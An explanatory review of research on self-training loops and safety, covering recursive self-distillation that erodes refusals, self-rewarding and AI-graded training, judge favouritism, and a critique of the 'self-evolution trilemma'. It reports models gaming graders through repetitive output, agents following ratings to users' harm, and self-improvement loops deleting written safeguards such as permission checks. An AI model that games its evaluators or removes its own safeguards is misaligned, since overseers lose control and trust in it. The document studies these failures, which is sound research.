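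## Models that train on their own answers or on one another's grades

A developer can create a closed feedback loop with a single model by training it on its own answers or on its own scores for them. Research on such methods has grown very quickly. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) gathered 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. Of these, 74% appeared in 2026, though the sample favours recent work. In nearly all of them, an automatic signal guides the process and people check the results. Chen and colleagues think the weak point of every such loop is the evaluator, meaning whatever decides that one output is better than another. If the evaluator scores only mathematics or code, a model can stop refusing harmful requests without its score falling.

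### Recursive self-distillation

In self-distillation, one model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees some extra context. For example, a developer who wants shorter answers can train the model to answer as if it had been told to "be brief", instead of adding that instruction to every request. The extra context can also be a worked example or a user's comment on an earlier answer.

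Let x be the request, f the extra context and y the answer. At each position t in the answer, the model computes two sets of probabilities for the next token, one with f and one without. Training reduces the KL divergence between them, added up along the answer:

L = Σₜ D( p(· | x, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ).

In the formula, the teacher's probabilities come first and the student's second. Training adjusts only the student's probabilities, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore f. This is the off-policy version, in which the model writes the answer with access to f. In the on-policy version, the model writes the answer without f, and the two distributions swap places.

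The procedure becomes recursive when the updated model serves as the teacher for the next update. Unlike a fixed teacher, a teacher that changes along with the student doesn't give it a target it can reach, because if f still shifts the updated model's answers, the next round of training adds that shift too.

### Progressive misalignment

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, tested what this procedure does to refusals. They used the 14-billion-weight versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, and 20 harmful requests that both models initially refused or answered safely. The extra context was a short cue, either "Excellent" or "I like Owls", that stayed the same for every request. Neither cue made the original models more likely to comply. For comparison, the researchers also used the cue "Do not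 help with my request".

On SORRY-Bench, whose questions did not overlap with the 20 training requests, off-policy training with "Excellent" raised the compliance rate from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. This took four passes through the 20 requests (80 updates) for Phi-4 and six (120 updates) for Qwen3. The owl cue raised Phi-4's rate to 89%. On-policy training took 20 to 50 passes and mostly raised compliance less, to between 47% and 57% with "Excellent", though Qwen3 reached 73% with the owl cue. The instruction not to help either lowered compliance or left it about the same.

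The models kept their general ability, scoring about as well as before on school mathematics problems and on a test of following instructions. A developer who relied on the usual benchmarks would therefore have noticed nothing wrong, whereas in ordinary model collapse the developer would see the text getting worse.

The effect grew with model size. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, the smallest became less compliant, and the largest became 64 percentage points more compliant. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to their context, so the same cue gives the student more to learn. It is not known whether the trend continues in the largest commercial models, which are well beyond this range.

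The researchers also tried a more realistic setup than a fixed cue about owls. Another model, Qwen3 8B, played a user who was either an enthusiastic learner or a practical person. They instructed it to accept refusals and never ask for an exception. In the off-policy runs, the user stated a style preference before the answer, and in the on-policy runs it commented afterwards. Qwen3 14B's compliance rate rose from 31% to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy.

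The simulated user's first comments praised the model for refusing. But this user could only be positive, so it would also praise a harmful answer once the model gave one. The flaw is still realistic, because many people thank a chatbot whatever it tells them.

The researchers also replaced some of the 20 harmful requests with harmless questions, such as how many days there are in a leap year. The table shows the compliance rate on SORRY-Bench, in per cent, after training with "Excellent". Each result comes from a single trained model.

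| Model and method | Before training | 15 harmful, 5 harmless | 10 harmful, 10 harmless | 5 harmful, 15 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, off-policy | 31 | 88 | 84 | 72 |
| Qwen3, on-policy | 31 | 49 | 48 | 14 |
| Phi-4, off-policy | 26 | 99 | 94 | 90 |
| Phi-4, on-policy | 26 | 79 | 98 | 75 |

Even five harmful requests undid most refusals in three of the four cases, but in the fourth, the same cue made Qwen3 safer. Phi-4's on-policy figures are also higher than in the runs with harmful requests alone, which contradicts the paper's summary. Some of these runs used a higher learning rate, so the training settings may matter as much as the mixture.

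Harmless questions chosen at random had no such effect on their own. The researchers then searched for harmless questions that would weaken refusals, and found sets that raised compliance to between 53% and 83%. A developer is unlikely to assemble such a set by accident, but the result means that reading the training questions is not a sufficient check.

A model can also comply with a harmful request without giving an answer that would help someone do harm. The Qwen3 model that complied with 83% of requests after training on the selected harmless questions scored only 24% on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that rates how harmful an answer is, presumably because many of its answers were vague or wrong. In another run, however, the 32-billion-weight model's StrongREJECT score rose by 65 points.

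### Why the recursion matters

In one control run, the researchers fine-tuned the original models directly on the 20 safe answers that the first teacher had written, and compliance fell slightly. In a second, they kept the original model as a frozen teacher while the student trained, and compliance did not rise. The effect appeared only when the model learned from its own updated versions, so the harmful requests, the cue and the extra training can't explain it by themselves.

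The frozen teacher also supplied the same 20 answers on every pass, while the recursive runs produced new ones each time. The control therefore does not separate the effect of the changing teacher from that of the changing text, although both are part of the recursion.

Suppose a model opens 1% of its replies to harmful requests in an unusually warm tone, and the cue doubles the odds of such an opening. A student of a frozen teacher can learn to open warmly about 2% of the time, and further training on that teacher won't raise the share. But if each student becomes the next teacher and the cue doubles the odds again each round, the share reaches 91% after ten rounds.

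Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a cause of this kind. They compared the original and updated models' probabilities at each position in the answer and found that the difference grew with training and was concentrated in the first few tokens. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had earlier argued that safety training mainly affects those tokens, so once refusing openings become less likely, little else prevents a harmful answer. If this is right, the instruction not to help is safe because it makes refusing openings even more likely.

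This explanation is incomplete. Both harmless cues left the original models' compliance unchanged or reduced it, so repeating the same shift should have made the models safer. The cue's effect must have changed direction at some point. Perhaps it first changed only how the models refused, and later versions no longer reliably went on to refuse after the new openings. This is a guess, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues also present their own explanation as a hypothesis.

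Traits in Roe and colleagues' preference-training chains also grew mostly when each round continued from the latest weights. When rounds restarted from the original model, only one combination of settings produced growth, and that growth stopped after the second round. Their models already had a trait to amplify, while Phi-4 and Qwen3 refused at first. But in both studies, the large changes occurred when a model kept training from its own most recent update.

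Roe and colleagues also found that strong amplification usually damaged the text. Sentences became short and repetitive, and one model trained on its own answers eventually wrote almost nothing but lucky emojis. They see this damage as a natural limit on runaway traits. That limit had little effect in the self-distillation study, where models complied with nearly all harmful requests while still writing coherently.

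The headline figures show how far compliance can rise, which may be further than it would rise in ordinary use. For each setting, the researchers chose the stage of training with the highest combined score on a separate set of harmful questions, after excluding stages at which more than 5% of answers were gibberish. With more training, the models eventually produced gibberish, such as repetitions of the cue. The study covers two families of open models, both of which already complied with more than a quarter of SORRY-Bench requests. It did not test self-distillation for its most common purpose, which is to improve a skill such as coding.

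In work on mathematics, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that self-distillation can suppress a model's expressions of uncertainty as it reasons. The model may then give wrong answers too confidently. Tests that only measure how often a model complies with harmful requests would not detect this kind of dishonesty.

### Written principles and self-rewarding models

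A model can also train on grades instead of answers. The best-known method that uses AI grades for safety is constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write a list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer. The model criticises its own answers to harmful requests, rewrites them to fit these principles, and trains on the rewritten versions. Next, a model compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices are used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Human raters in that study found the resulting model less harmful than a comparable one trained on human feedback.

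Human judgement enters the loop only once, through the written principles. After that, the grades depend on how the grading model interprets the principles. If developers also keep training the grader, its interpretation of "harmful" can change while their wording stays the same.

In self-rewarding training, which Weizhe Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024, a model writes several answers to a request, scores them against a marking scheme and trains to prefer the ones it scored highly. The updated model then writes and scores the next batch. As in recursive self-distillation, the standard changes along with the model it is supposed to improve.

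*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why such training can improve steadily instead of collapsing. Its error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples, so four times as many samples halve the bound. A poor starting model can make a single round fail, but its influence shrinks over repeated rounds. The paper attributes this to growing internal consistency and stability. But consistency is a weak guarantee of ethical behavior, because a model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong about what is harmful.

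Even when the preferences come from outside, the model influences them by writing the answers that raters compare. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examines the case where a model's better answers also tend to contain a bias, so raters who choose the better answer also reward the bias. The researchers repeatedly collected new preferences and retrained the reward model. In the first three rounds, the share of biased answers rose quickly, approaching 100%. It rose more slowly in the fourth round and much less in the fifth, because the data contained fewer pairs in which only the preferred answer was biased.

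The loop's partial self-correction is fairly encouraging. But answer quality was also improving more slowly by then, and a developer who stopped after two or three rounds would have stopped when the bias was close to its worst.

### Judges that favour related models

If one model writes a student model's training data and also grades the student, it may reward its own style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this using OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 as teachers. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained two small models on each set of answers. All three teachers then judged the students against one another on two benchmarks of open-ended questions.

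The preference leakage score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher judges with its average win rate across the two teachers being compared. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Its average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that, so the leakage is 20%. The published score averages this figure over both students in a pair.

Averaged over the two benchmarks, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with students based on Mistral-7B and 27.9% with students based on Qwen-2.5-14B. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage, at −0.1% and 1.7%. Favouritism therefore depends on the pair of models, and results for one pair are a poor guide to another. The bias also grew as the teacher's text made up more of the training data.

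This result could mislead a developer who uses one model as both teacher and judge. The student's scores would rise as it became more like its teacher, even if an independent judge saw no improvement.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied a broader kind of favouritism, towards models from the judge's own family. It used two models from each of four open families, one as judge and the other as contestant: Llama, Qwen, Google's Gemma and Yi. Every judge compared every pair of contestants in both orders on 194 prompts, making 9,312 judgements.

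A Qwen judge might prefer Qwen's answers simply because they are better, so Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges rated the same model's answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4% on average, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 for Yi and 3.4 for Llama. Counting only how often each judge preferred its own model's answers would have made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi hardly biased at all, mostly because Qwen's answers were stronger.

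The judges' preference for answers from their own model family persisted when the researchers controlled for human judgements of quality, although the two human raters agreed on only about two thirds of the items. Judges also assigned the average token in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave to tokens from other families. Controlling for this familiarity reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Familiarity is therefore a plausible explanation for the preference, but the analysis does not prove that it is the cause.

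A lift of seven points matters because neighbouring models in the ranking that Awuni and colleagues used for comparison were typically about one point apart. The judges also changed their choice in 55.4% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places, so a developer who trains on such grades is partly training on the order in which the answers were shown.

A student can also influence the grades it gets from a model that is neither part of its training loop nor an earlier version of itself. In on-policy distillation, which several recent open models use, the student writes an answer and a fixed outside teacher supplies the probability of each token. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that students exploited this by repeating themselves. The share of answers with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4% during training, and one student wrote "I hope it is correct"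 149 times in a mathematics answer.

Once a phrase has occurred many times, even a good model predicts that it will occur again. Sixteen repetitions reduced the KL divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63, and the teacher continued the student's loops in 93% of cases. The divergence fell because both models make nearly the same predictions on repetitive text, not because the student had learned to reason like its teacher. Close agreement with an outside model is therefore not necessarily a sign of quality.

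### Rewards that grow with confidence

In mathematics, developers often reward a model for reaching the known correct answer. If they don't have the answers, they can have the model attempt each problem many times and reward the attempts that match its most common answer. Another method rewards the model's confidence, measured by how far its probabilities for each token are from an even spread over the vocabulary. Neither method needs a person to grade the answers, and both assume that a confident model is usually right.

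He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed a range of these methods and concluded that they all strengthen the preferences the model already has. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, majority voting pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards one, whether or not that answer is correct.

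Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time and various others in the remaining 15%. With enough attempts, the wrong answer wins the vote. If each round of training doubles the winning answer's odds, after five rounds the model gives that wrong answer 96% of the time and the correct one less than 3% of the time. On a problem where the correct answer starts at 60%, the same training raises it to 98%. A model that is usually right will therefore improve on average, but where its most common answer is wrong, it will come to give that answer almost every time.

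By itself, this calculation predicts that accuracy will rise and then level off. He and colleagues found that it consistently rose and then fell, and that the timing depended more on the original model than on technical choices. Mistakes on some problems evidently spread to others. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the accuracy of the majority answers declined steadily before the model's performance collapsed. When the researchers excluded the wrong majority answers from training, performance remained stable. This is good evidence that those answers caused the collapse, but a closed loop cannot use the same fix, because excluding wrong answers requires knowing the correct ones.

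*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found problems in every model it tested for long enough, except one specialised in mathematics. A small Llama model became worse at mathematics while its reward kept rising. The specialised model stayed stable only when its reward came from majority voting, and collapsed after about 200 steps when it was rewarded for its own certainty.

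These methods do have safe uses. He and colleagues found that training on a small set of problems did not lead to collapse, even when the model initially favoured the wrong answer to all of them. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is unsettled when training without labels works, and some reported gains may come from test problems already in a model's training data.

Researchers could detect the decline in all of these experiments because they had an answer key, which few ethical questions have. If a model votes on whether to report a colleague's minor fraud, the vote measures only how consistently the model gives one answer. Training on that vote would make the model more certain but no better informed.

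### Agents that learn from their own experience

An agent is a language model that pursues a goal in several steps, using tools and reacting to the results. Some agents improve by training on tasks they set themselves, and others by keeping notes on what worked. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether either kind of learning weakens safety.

In one method, a model invents coding tasks, solves them and trains on the results. Safety declined in every model tested, and regular measurements over 200 training steps showed that the decline was gradual. Several were base models, which had not yet received the usual safety training and so had less restraint to lose. But a Llama model that had received such training also became less safe after learning from tasks in environments it had generated. An agent that operates a computer lost its ability to refuse harmful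 instructions and began to click on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

Notes alone could have a similar effect. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, worked through three rounds of real software problems and summarised its successful strategies. With those summaries in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and produced working harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%. It apparently neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter of cases.

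The agent's weights had not changed, so deleting the notes should restore the refusals. It is less clear what in the notes made the agent refuse less. Advice on persisting with a difficult bug might discourage refusal, but a long block of technical text could also distract the model from the harm in a request. Comparing the agent with and without notes does not distinguish between these explanations.

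An agent can also learn the wrong goal from experience. Shao and colleagues gave several leading models of 2025 invented records of past cases and user ratings. In more than 60% of new cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned good ratings, even though it harmed the user or the business. A medical agent whose reassuring answers had been rated highly told someone who had been shot to try deep breathing. The researchers wrote the records by hand so that good ratings would conflict with the interests of the user or the business, so the figure does not measure how often such conflicts arise in practice.

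*SEABench* (2026) compared agents before and after they had learned from experience. After learning, they completed 47.2% of the test tasks, up from 35.7%, but their safety failures also rose, from 833 (24%) to 1,105 (32%) of 3,435 attempts. The benchmark focuses on situations in which user satisfaction and other pressures lead to unsafe behaviour, so both failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The increase is more informative than either rate, and it suggests a trade-off between learning to finish tasks and learning when not to finish them.

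### When self-training improves safety

Self-generated data can also make a model safer. In the study of progressive misalignment, plain fine-tuning on a model's own safe answers slightly reduced compliance, and self-distillation with an instruction not to help reduced it or left it about the same. The same paper mentions earlier uses of distillation for this purpose. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues trained a model to behave without a prompt as it did when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Meta used a similar method in the safety training of Llama 2.

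More recent work follows the same approach. *ThinkSafe* mainly tested models that write their own safety data, though it also reported worse reasoning when a DeepSeek model learned from Qwen's. It steers a model towards refusing harmful requests while the model writes examples, then trains the model on them. Ruiyang Qin and colleagues also used self-distillation in 2026 to improve safety across languages. But Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues found that self-distillation did little to improve alignment when they trained models on feedback from user conversations. Their setting is closer to the one with simulated users who praised everything.

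The successful methods use context that describes safe behaviour, whereas "Excellent" and a comment about owls do not. They also tend to use a fixed set of answers or a fixed instruction whose content people choose. This comparison across studies can't establish which difference matters most. An instruction to refuse could still lose its effect over hundreds of recursive updates, and a cheerful cue might be harmless if developers kept the original model as the teacher.

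*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that agents that learn from experience became less safe even when that experience came only from harmless tasks. Adding examples of refusals to their experience reduced unsafe behaviour, but the agents then refused too often. A compliance rate alone would not show this.

Chen and colleagues' survey suggests why safety is a difficult target for self-training. They rank evaluators from most to least reliable, starting with formal proof checkers and ending with a model's unaided assessment of itself, and observe that self-improvement works best with the more reliable ones. A proof checker gives the same verdict however often the model changes. No such checker exists for harm, and the usual substitutes are a model that applies written principles or a judge trained on people's past decisions. These can work well for a few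 rounds, but the next model also learns the grader's mistakes.

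## The claim that safety must decay in a sealed society of AI systems

In the self-distillation experiments, a single model lost most of its refusals by learning from its own updates. In February 2026 a group of researchers made a much broader claim, about whole societies of agents that learn from one another. According to their "self-evolution trilemma", no such society can combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation from people and the outside world, and safety that never declines. (*Qualixar OS* (2026) uses the same name for an unrelated result about optimisation, value capture and generalisation.)

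The proof and experiments behind the claim support a weaker conclusion. If the full claim is right, better models and training methods can't make a closed loop safe, and developers will always need evidence from outside the loop.

### Safety as closeness to human values

The argument starts from a reference distribution, π*, which gives every possible output the probability it would have if the society reflected human values. Some of these outputs form the safe set, S. At round t the society has its own distribution over outputs, Pₜ, and the researchers measure its safety by the KL divergence

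D(π*‖Pₜ).

Safety is perfect when the divergence is zero and declines as the divergence grows. Nobody can write π* down, and people disagree about what it should contain, so the divergence is a theoretical quantity that no experiment can measure directly.

In each round the agents generate N outputs by sampling from Pₜ. They then train on those outputs by maximum likelihood. If Θₜ stands for the state of the whole society at round t, isolation means that human values can influence the next state only through the current one:

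π* → Θₜ → Θₜ₊₁.

A new human document, a correction or a measurement would open a second route from π* to the next state and end the isolation.

### Information that cannot grow

The first part of the proof uses the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Mutual information, I(X; Y), measures how much knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. If X affects Z only through Y, then Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does. For the sealed society, this gives

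I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ).

The agents can't learn more about human values than their first models contained, however long they talk among themselves. This step of the argument is correct, and it limits what a closed loop can achieve.

However, the inequality does not require the information to decrease. A society that stores an untouched copy of its first models keeps all of it, however much its other models change. The paper's conclusion that information about safety constraints "inevitably decays" therefore does not follow.

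Mutual information measures how much the models' state reveals about human rules, not whether the models follow them. Suppose people hold either rule A or rule B, with equal probability, and the society's models follow the rule people hold with a probability of 90%. Their state then contains 0.53 bits of information about the human rule. If an update reversed every decision, the models would follow that rule only 10% of the time, but their state would still contain 0.53 bits, because anyone who knew of the reversal could undo it. A society that refused every request would never help a criminal, even though its state would contain no information about which requests people consider harmful.

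Mutual information with π* is only meaningful if π* could have been different. If human values are a single fixed distribution, the mutual information is always zero and the inequality holds trivially.

### Rare outputs that drop out of the sample

The second part of the proof is meant to show that safety does fall. It begins with the finite-sample loss behind model collapse: in some rounds a rare set of outputs, A, is missing from the sample by chance, so training contains nothing that directly maintains it. The researchers assume that its expected probability shrinks whenever neither A nor anything in its "neighbourhood" appears in the sample:

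E[Pₜ₊₁(A)] ≤ (1 − η) · Pₜ(A) + r.

Here η is a constant between zero and one, and r is a remainder that depends on the sample size. The theorem applies this to a safe region that makes up a substantial part of the human reference but whose neighbourhood has a probability of only about 1/N in the society's outputs. The probability that the region loses can move to harmful outputs, which is called unsafe leakage, or to other safe outputs, which is called safe-mode collapse. In safe-mode collapse, the society remains harmless but its outputs become less varied. Both increase the divergence.

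The theorem assumes much of what it is supposed to establish. With 10,000 samples per round, a region might make up 1% of the reference but only 0.01% of the society's outputs at the start. The society is then already a hundred times less likely than it should be to produce these outputs, and the theorem does not explain how it got there. The corollary rightly concludes only that isolated self-evolution "typically" moves towards degradation if training enters such a stage, but the paper's abstract overstates this as "impossible".

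The claim that unsampled regions decay is also an assumption about how neural networks generalise, and the evidence for it is mixed. When the training data contained no refusals, models in the self-distillation study kept refusing after training on random harmless questions, while in the imprinting study one student refused less and another refused more. These results could fit the assumption if harmless answers count as neighbours of refusals. But "neighbourhood" has no stated definition, so it is hard to see what would count against the assumption. Also, when a region's probability is around 1/N, even a tiny remainder r can be large enough for the inequality to allow that probability to grow.

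A more serious problem is that the assumption covers only the rounds in which a region goes missing. The simplest learner copies the frequencies in its sample. For this learner, a rare output's expected share stays the same, because the rounds that over-represent the output offset the rounds that miss it.

The same holds for the safe set as a whole. If 99% of a society's outputs are safe, the expected share stays at 99% in every round, so sampling does not push the society towards harm. Even if sampling removes all variety and leaves a single output, that output has a 99% chance of being safe.

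Samples can also miss harmful outputs. In a well-aligned model, these are rarer than most safe outputs, so samples miss them more often, and under the researchers' assumption they should decay too. The theorem predicts only losses of safety because it covers only regions inside the safe set.

### A measure that penalises repetition

The claim that the expected divergence never falls is correct for the simplest learner. When an output loses share, KL divergence rises by more than it would fall if the output gained the same share. If an output makes up 1% of the reference, halving its share from 1% to 0.5% adds 0.0069 to the divergence, while raising it to 1.5% subtracts only 0.0041. Random changes that cancel out on average therefore still increase the expected divergence.

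A growing divergence need not mean growing danger. Suppose the reference distribution gives equal probability to 100 safe answers. One model gives harmful answers half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the 100 safe ones. Its divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. A second model never gives a harmful answer, but it repeats one safe answer 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% evenly among the other 99. Its divergence is 4.50, so by this measure it is far less safe than the first model. The first model would have to give harmful answers about 98.9% of the time to score as badly.

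The narrowing of safe outputs is a loss, especially if the missing answers are minority viewpoints or advice for unusual cases, but most people would call it a loss of diversity, not safety. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) defines safety loss in a way closer to the ordinary meaning. Self-evolution degrades safety if the model's average probability of refusing a set of harmful prompts falls more than a fixed amount below the original model's. The paper aims to keep this loss within a provable bound while the model improves. Its definition has the opposite weakness, since a model that refused everything would pass, but it doesn't treat repetition as harm.

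### Twenty rounds with Qwen3-8B

The researchers tested their prediction on two systems of agents built on the small model Qwen3-8B and ran each for 20 rounds. One system updates the agents' weights by reinforcement learning. A questioner writes questions, a solver trains on them, and the solver's results are used to train the questioner. The other keeps the weights fixed. In each round, one agent discusses a topic with all the others, and a summary goes into memory.

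After each round, the researchers attacked the agents with 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. They used GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a request. They rated the answers for harmfulness from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm). They also tested the agents on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

In the system that updates weights, the harmfulness score rose from 3.6 to 4.1, attacks succeeded more often, and the agents chose fewer truthful answers. In the memory system, resistance to attack declined more slowly but truthfulness fell faster. The researchers suggest that summarising many conversations spreads and reinforces factual errors, which is plausible, though they didn't test it separately.

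The starting score of 3.6 is a problem for an experiment about losing safety, because it is already almost two thirds of the way from 1 to the maximum of 5. The attack often defeated the agents' safeguards before any evolution, so the experiment mainly shows a weak defence becoming weaker. It doesn't show whether the agents also began to answer harmful requests that came without an attack. With only 50 requests, each score has a standard error of up to about 0.27. A steady trend over 20 rounds is more convincing than the difference between two scores, but the rounds aren't independent, because each builds on the previous one.

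The most important omission is a comparison run in which the agents also received human data, human corrections or an outside safety check. Without one, the researchers can't attribute the decline to isolation. Twenty rounds of reinforcement learning on any narrow task might weaken a small model's resistance to attack, whether or not the system is sealed.

It is also unclear how sealed the first system was. It follows *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Meta for agents that search for information. In the original version, both the questioner and the solver use a search engine over English Wikipedia, their only source of outside knowledge. The trilemma paper doesn't say whether its system kept the search engine. If it did, human-written text reached the agents in every round and the system was not isolated. Without the search engine, the method tested was substantially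 different from the original.

The framework's training also differs from the update in the proof, which is maximum-likelihood training on a random sample. The solver receives a reward when its answer matches the questioner's. The questioner's reward for difficulty is highest when exactly one of the solver's attempts is correct, and zero when all of them succeed or all fail. If k of n attempts are correct, with k at least 1, this reward is (n − k)/(n − 1). With five attempts, it is 1 for one correct answer and 0.25 for four. Both models also receive a penalty based on KL divergence. Neither reward depends on safety. The memory system does not update its weights, so the proof's training step does not apply to it.

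Twenty rounds is also far more than the original method seems to need. Yue and colleagues found that most of the benefit came early and that further rounds brought little or no improvement. The average accuracy of their larger model, with 7 billion weights, rose from 36.6% to 37.2% in the second round, then fell to 36.0% in the third. Some of the decline in the Qwen3-8B agents could therefore be general damage from training past the useful point. Those agents were tested only on attacks and truthfulness, so the results can't distinguish general damage from a specific loss of safety.

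The researchers also describe conversations on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, but these are selected examples without a control. No one seems to have published a replication of the Qwen3-8B runs or a direct reply to the proof.

### Selection in systems that are not sealed

Safety also declines in agents that receive outside information, which suggests that isolation is not the main cause. In *SEABench*, agents that learned from experience and feedback had more safety failures than paired agents that did not evolve. The Qwen3-8B experiment has no such control. The gap held across tasks and types of harm, but it can only be attributed to self-evolution as a whole, not to a particular note or tool.

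*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* followed agents for up to 800 steps and identified experience of carrying out tasks as a key driver of the decline in safety. The more strongly that experience emphasised execution, the more unsafe the agents became. This suggests a simple alternative to the trilemma, which is that agents become less safe because their learning process rewards finishing tasks and caution sometimes gets in the way. This problem would affect open societies as well as sealed ones.

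Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, explain why self-modification makes this worse. In an ordinary agent, the weights and tools stay fixed after deployment. In a self-evolving agent, any component can change, including the ones that check for danger. Optimisation can therefore alter or remove a permission check that slows the agent down.

*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) tested this claim directly in 411 self-improvement loops. Each loop edits the model's instructions while its weights stay fixed. In one environment, four written safeguards help stop an agent from using another person's login details. Most loops proposed deleting one safeguard in each of eight generations. An acceptance rule then compared the old and new instructions on a fresh batch of 40 tasks, about a tenth of which contained a trap.

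The safeguards overlapped, so deleting one usually caused no visible harm as long as another still worked. A "greedy" rule, which accepted any version that solved more tasks, let through 48% of the proposed deletions in one set of loops. Most were accepted because of noise, since the deletions had almost no real effect on success. Five of the six greedy loops ended without adequate protection. A stricter rule, which required a statistically significant improvement, let through 4% of deletions, and all six of its loops stayed protected.

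This random loss is the closest thing in these experiments to the trilemma's mechanism, and a better test largely prevented it. But the stricter rule did not help when a safeguard really did slow the agent down. If deleting it raises the success rate by g, and the difference between the two versions on a single task has standard deviation σ, the strict rule accepts the deletion with a probability of approximately

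Φ(g√n/σ − 1.645),

where n is the number of tasks in the batch and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With g = 0.15 and σ = 0.5, this is 38% for 20 tasks, 60% for 40 and 95% for 120. More evidence about performance makes the deletion more likely, because the improvement is real and the lost protection does not appear in the score.

The experiments followed the same pattern. In a second environment, where agents cleaned up files, the researchers made one safeguard reduce task success by 0.15. All six loops stayed protected with 20 tasks per batch, but all six lost their protection with 40. Outside information about performance therefore doesn't preserve safety if nobody measures the safeguards.

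Some losses remained hidden even when the loop checked for harm. One loop accepted three deletions while its checks showed no new harm, yet its final instructions led to misuse of login details in 2.5% of runs. When So and colleagues gave the same instructions to a weaker model, misuse rose to 57.5%. By contrast, loops that could not edit the safety text kept all their safeguards while the other instructions continued to change. Continued self-improvement therefore does not require the loss of safeguards, at least when they are written rules that a developer can lock.

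*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, reaches a similar view. It describes drift through repeated selection of useful updates as a possible mechanism, not as proof that usefulness and safety must conflict. It also notes that few studies check whether an agent stays safe when it resumes learning after a repair.

### A rival limit on self-improvement

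*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) presents a different impossibility theorem, about the limits of the safety check. In its model, a system repeatedly proposes changes to its own weights, and a gate accepts or rejects each one. At step n, the gate accepts an unsafe change with probability δₙ and a safe one with probability TPRₙ. Scrivens requires the sum of all δₙ to be finite, so that the total risk is bounded, and the sum of all TPRₙ to be infinite, so that the system never stops improving.

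If the gate is a classifier, and safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features it examines, the two probabilities are linked by

TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β,

where C and β are constants and β is less than one. A gate that becomes stricter quickly enough, for example with δₙ shrinking like 1/n², must eventually reject almost all good changes as well. Under certain technical conditions, the total number of accepted improvements is then finite. There are slower schedules for which this proof fails, but Scrivens also gives a limit for any finite number of steps.

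Take a million steps and a total risk budget of 1, which allows a δ of one in a million at each step. If safe and unsafe changes differ by one standard deviation on the classifier's scale, the best possible classifier accepts a safe change with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.000001) + 1) = Φ(−3.75) ≈ 0.000087.

Even if all million proposals were safe, the gate would accept only about 87 of them, whereas a gate that accepts half of all safe changes would accept 500,000. The budget allows an average of one accepted unsafe change if every proposal is unsafe, which is not especially strict.

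A gate that requires a mathematical proof of safety avoids the limit, because an unsafe change cannot have a sound proof of safety. Scrivens' example gate accepts a change if it is too small to carry the system across a known safety boundary. In a test on GPT-2, the gate accepted 35% of safe changes to an adapter with 147,456 weights, but the guarantee relied on estimated constants. Without such estimates, the guarantee covered at most 17,408 weights.

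This theorem does not depend on isolation. Its limit applies to an open system with an imperfect classifier, but not to a sealed society with a sound proof checker. If people could define harm precisely enough for such a checker, a sealed society could in principle keep improving without accepting an unsafe change, and the trilemma would be false as a general statement. Nobody can write that definition for most ethical questions, so this exception is currently of little practical help.

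### What a sealed society cannot learn

The strongest part of the trilemma concerns changes in the outside world after the society is sealed. If people change a law, discover that a medicine is dangerous or revise their view of what is fair, the agents have no information about the change beyond what they could already have predicted. By the data processing inequality, no amount of discussion or retraining within the society can supply the missing information, so the agents' behaviour can become unsafe even if it stays the same.

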